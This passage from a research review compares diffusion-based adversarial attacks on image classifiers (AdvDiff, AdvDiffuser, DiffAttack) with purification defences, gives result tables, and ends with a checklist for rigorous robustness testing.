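Each kind of training helps most against the attack that produced its training images. Training on AdvDiff images doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, but two-thirds of AdvDiff's attacks still work afterwards. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the unlimited number of random starting codes, which no fixed training set can cover. Flipped labels may be another reason. If about 10% of the 10,000 training images show the wrong digit, the classifier has learned from about 1,000 incorrect labels. Flips among the test images would also lower the measured accuracy, because a classifier that correctly identifies a flipped digit is marked wrong.

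Chen and colleagues ran a broader test on CIFAR-10. They trained one classifier on AdvDiffuser images made from photographs and another on images generated from scratch. The comparison classifier, by Engstrom and colleagues, had ordinary adversarial training with a Euclidean limit:

| Test | From photographs | From scratch | Both | Engstrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% | 90.2% |
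| Pixel limit of 8/255 | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 33.4% |
| Euclidean limit of 1 | 7.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 38.6% |
| JPEG corruption | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Colour changes | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Perceptual distance limit | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| Small spatial distortions | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their classifiers gain some robustness against every attack, including types they weren't trained on. The benefit is clearest against the attack with a perceptual limit, which reduces the comparison classifier's accuracy to zero. All four classifiers perform about equally against colour changes, and 1.5% accuracy under spatial distortion shows very little robustness. The size of the gains is uncertain because the table has no row for a normally trained classifier under these attacks.

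Training on images generated from scratch lowers accuracy on clean images by 33.5 percentage points from the 94.7% that the same architecture reaches with normal training. Mixing the two kinds of image gave results between the two in every row. Chen and colleagues report no label check on the training images, and wrong labels would lower clean accuracy in this way. Labelling a sample of those images to check would take fewer resources than another training run.

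### How newer defences handle guided images

The results above date from 2023 and 2024, and purification has changed since then. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several purifiers on guided images and proposed a new one. Xuelong Dai is the first author of both that paper and AdvDiff, so the test was not independent, although Dai knew the attack well.

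The new defence first blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of its 14 neighbours in a three-by-five block. A super-resolution diffusion model, which restores detail to blurred pictures, then rebuilds the image in 15 steps. The blurring is meant to remove fine adversarial patterns before the diffusion model can reproduce them.

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy after purification. The controls for AdvDiff are unguided images from the same diffusion model, and those for DiffAttack are photographs:

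| Purifier | AdvDiff's controls | AdvDiff | DiffAttack's controls | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.5% | 24.8% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.5% | 25.4% | 66.9% | 60.2% |
| Filter and super-resolution | 97.8% | 42.2% | 75.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 97.6% | 43.1% | 74.9% | 66.4% |

The newer defence improves on DiffPure, but AdvDiff still reduces its accuracy by more than half, while DiffAttack reduces it by only about 10 percentage points. Dai, Wang and colleagues suggest that DiffAttack is easier to defend against because it changes existing photographs, which makes it more like a conventional perturbation. On CIFAR-10, AdvDiff reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 95.4% to 21.6% and the fine-tuned defence's from 96.9% to 37.7%.

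According to AdvDiff, its attack is strong against purifiers because they use the same diffusion models as the attack and so treat the adversarial changes as natural. This explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than ImageNet, where the attack used a latent model and DiffPure normally uses a pixel-space one, yet the results on the two datasets are similar.

Flipped or unclear labels could explain part of both. DiffPure's 24.8% accuracy corresponds to a success rate of 75.2%, the same as untargeted AdvDiff's in the earlier paper. The later paper doesn't say which version it used, but the match suggests it was the untargeted one, whose images are the most likely to no longer fit their labels. Without human labels, we can't tell whether 43% is close to the best possible score or far below it.

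Amerehi and Healy attacked photographs, rather than guided images, by changing their pixels and the strength and phase of their spatial frequencies. For the two transformers, the distortions were mainly in the middle and low frequencies, yet purification restored much of the lost accuracy. Purification can therefore undo small changes even when they are coarse. If an image only just crosses the classifier's boundary, a slight change from purification can move it back to the correct side.

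### Attacks adapted to the defence

None of these tests adapted AdvDiff to the purifier. Dai, Wang and colleagues report adapted attacks for conventional perturbations, and these can lower accuracy much further. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 70.64% that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes to the original DiffPure paper. Accuracy fell to 46.8% under PGD that averages the gradient over many random draws of noise.

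*Keep It Real* (2025) found a larger gap for a diffusion-based purifier. An attack without useful gradients left the classifier with 69% accuracy. When the gradient passed through the whole defence, accuracy averaged 28.1% over iterations 50 to 100 of PGD and fell as low as 21.9%. The second attack took two days on two A100 graphics cards, which helps explain why many papers skip this test.

The blurring defence has not faced an equally strong attack. Dai, Wang and colleagues wrote the filter so that it blocks gradients, which they present as an advantage, and computed their adapted attacks only through the diffusion part. But the filter averages neighbouring pixels, a simple linear operation that an attacker can rewrite to pass gradients. Their 66.9% accuracy under adapted PGD on ImageNet is therefore probably too high, and an AdvDiff attack that included the filter might also lower the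 42%.

### A checklist for a robustness test

1. Generate a control for every adversarial image, with the same seed, prompt and settings but no adversarial guidance. Run the controls through every classifier and defence in the test. If a classifier also mislabels many controls, check its preprocessing and list of labels first.
2. Save the images as ordinary 8-bit files, reload them and classify them again. Dai, Wang and colleagues found that conversion to normal pixel values, together with the classifier's own preprocessing, undid about 38% of AutoAttack's successes.
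3. Have at least three people label each image in a random sample, with controls and adversarial images mixed together. Let them answer "both" or "neither" as well as either class, and don't tell them which answer to expect. If 300 images contain no flips, the true rate is probably below 1%; with 50 images, it could still be about 6%.
4. Count a success only if people confirm the true label of both the control and the adversarial image, and the classifier gets the first right and the second wrong. Suppose that people accept 950 of 1,000 controls and the classifier labels 900 of those correctly. If guidance makes it mislabel 810 of the 900 and people confirm 729 of these, the valid success rate is 729 out of 900, or 81%. If guided images from the other 100 seeds also get wrong labels, the raw rate would be 91%.
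5. Test transfer on several classifiers, including at least one with a different architecture. State whether the attack was targeted, and report each classifier's error on the controls beside its error on the adversarial images.
6. Run PGD on the control images with the same number of classifier gradients. If PGD finds as many errors and they transfer equally well, the guided images add little to the test.
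7. Attack each defended classifier directly, with gradients through every part of the defence. Where a part blocks gradients, rewrite it or substitute a smooth approximation on the way back. Where the defence is random, average the gradient over several draws.
8. Purify each finished image several times and report how often the wrong label returns. DiffPure took 13.3 seconds per ImageNet image in Dai, Wang and colleagues' tests, so ten runs on 1,000 images would take about 37 hours on similar hardware. A smaller sample may have to do.
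9. Use the original code for competing attacks where it exists, and publish the code for any version written from scratch, along with the seeds, the images and the human labels.
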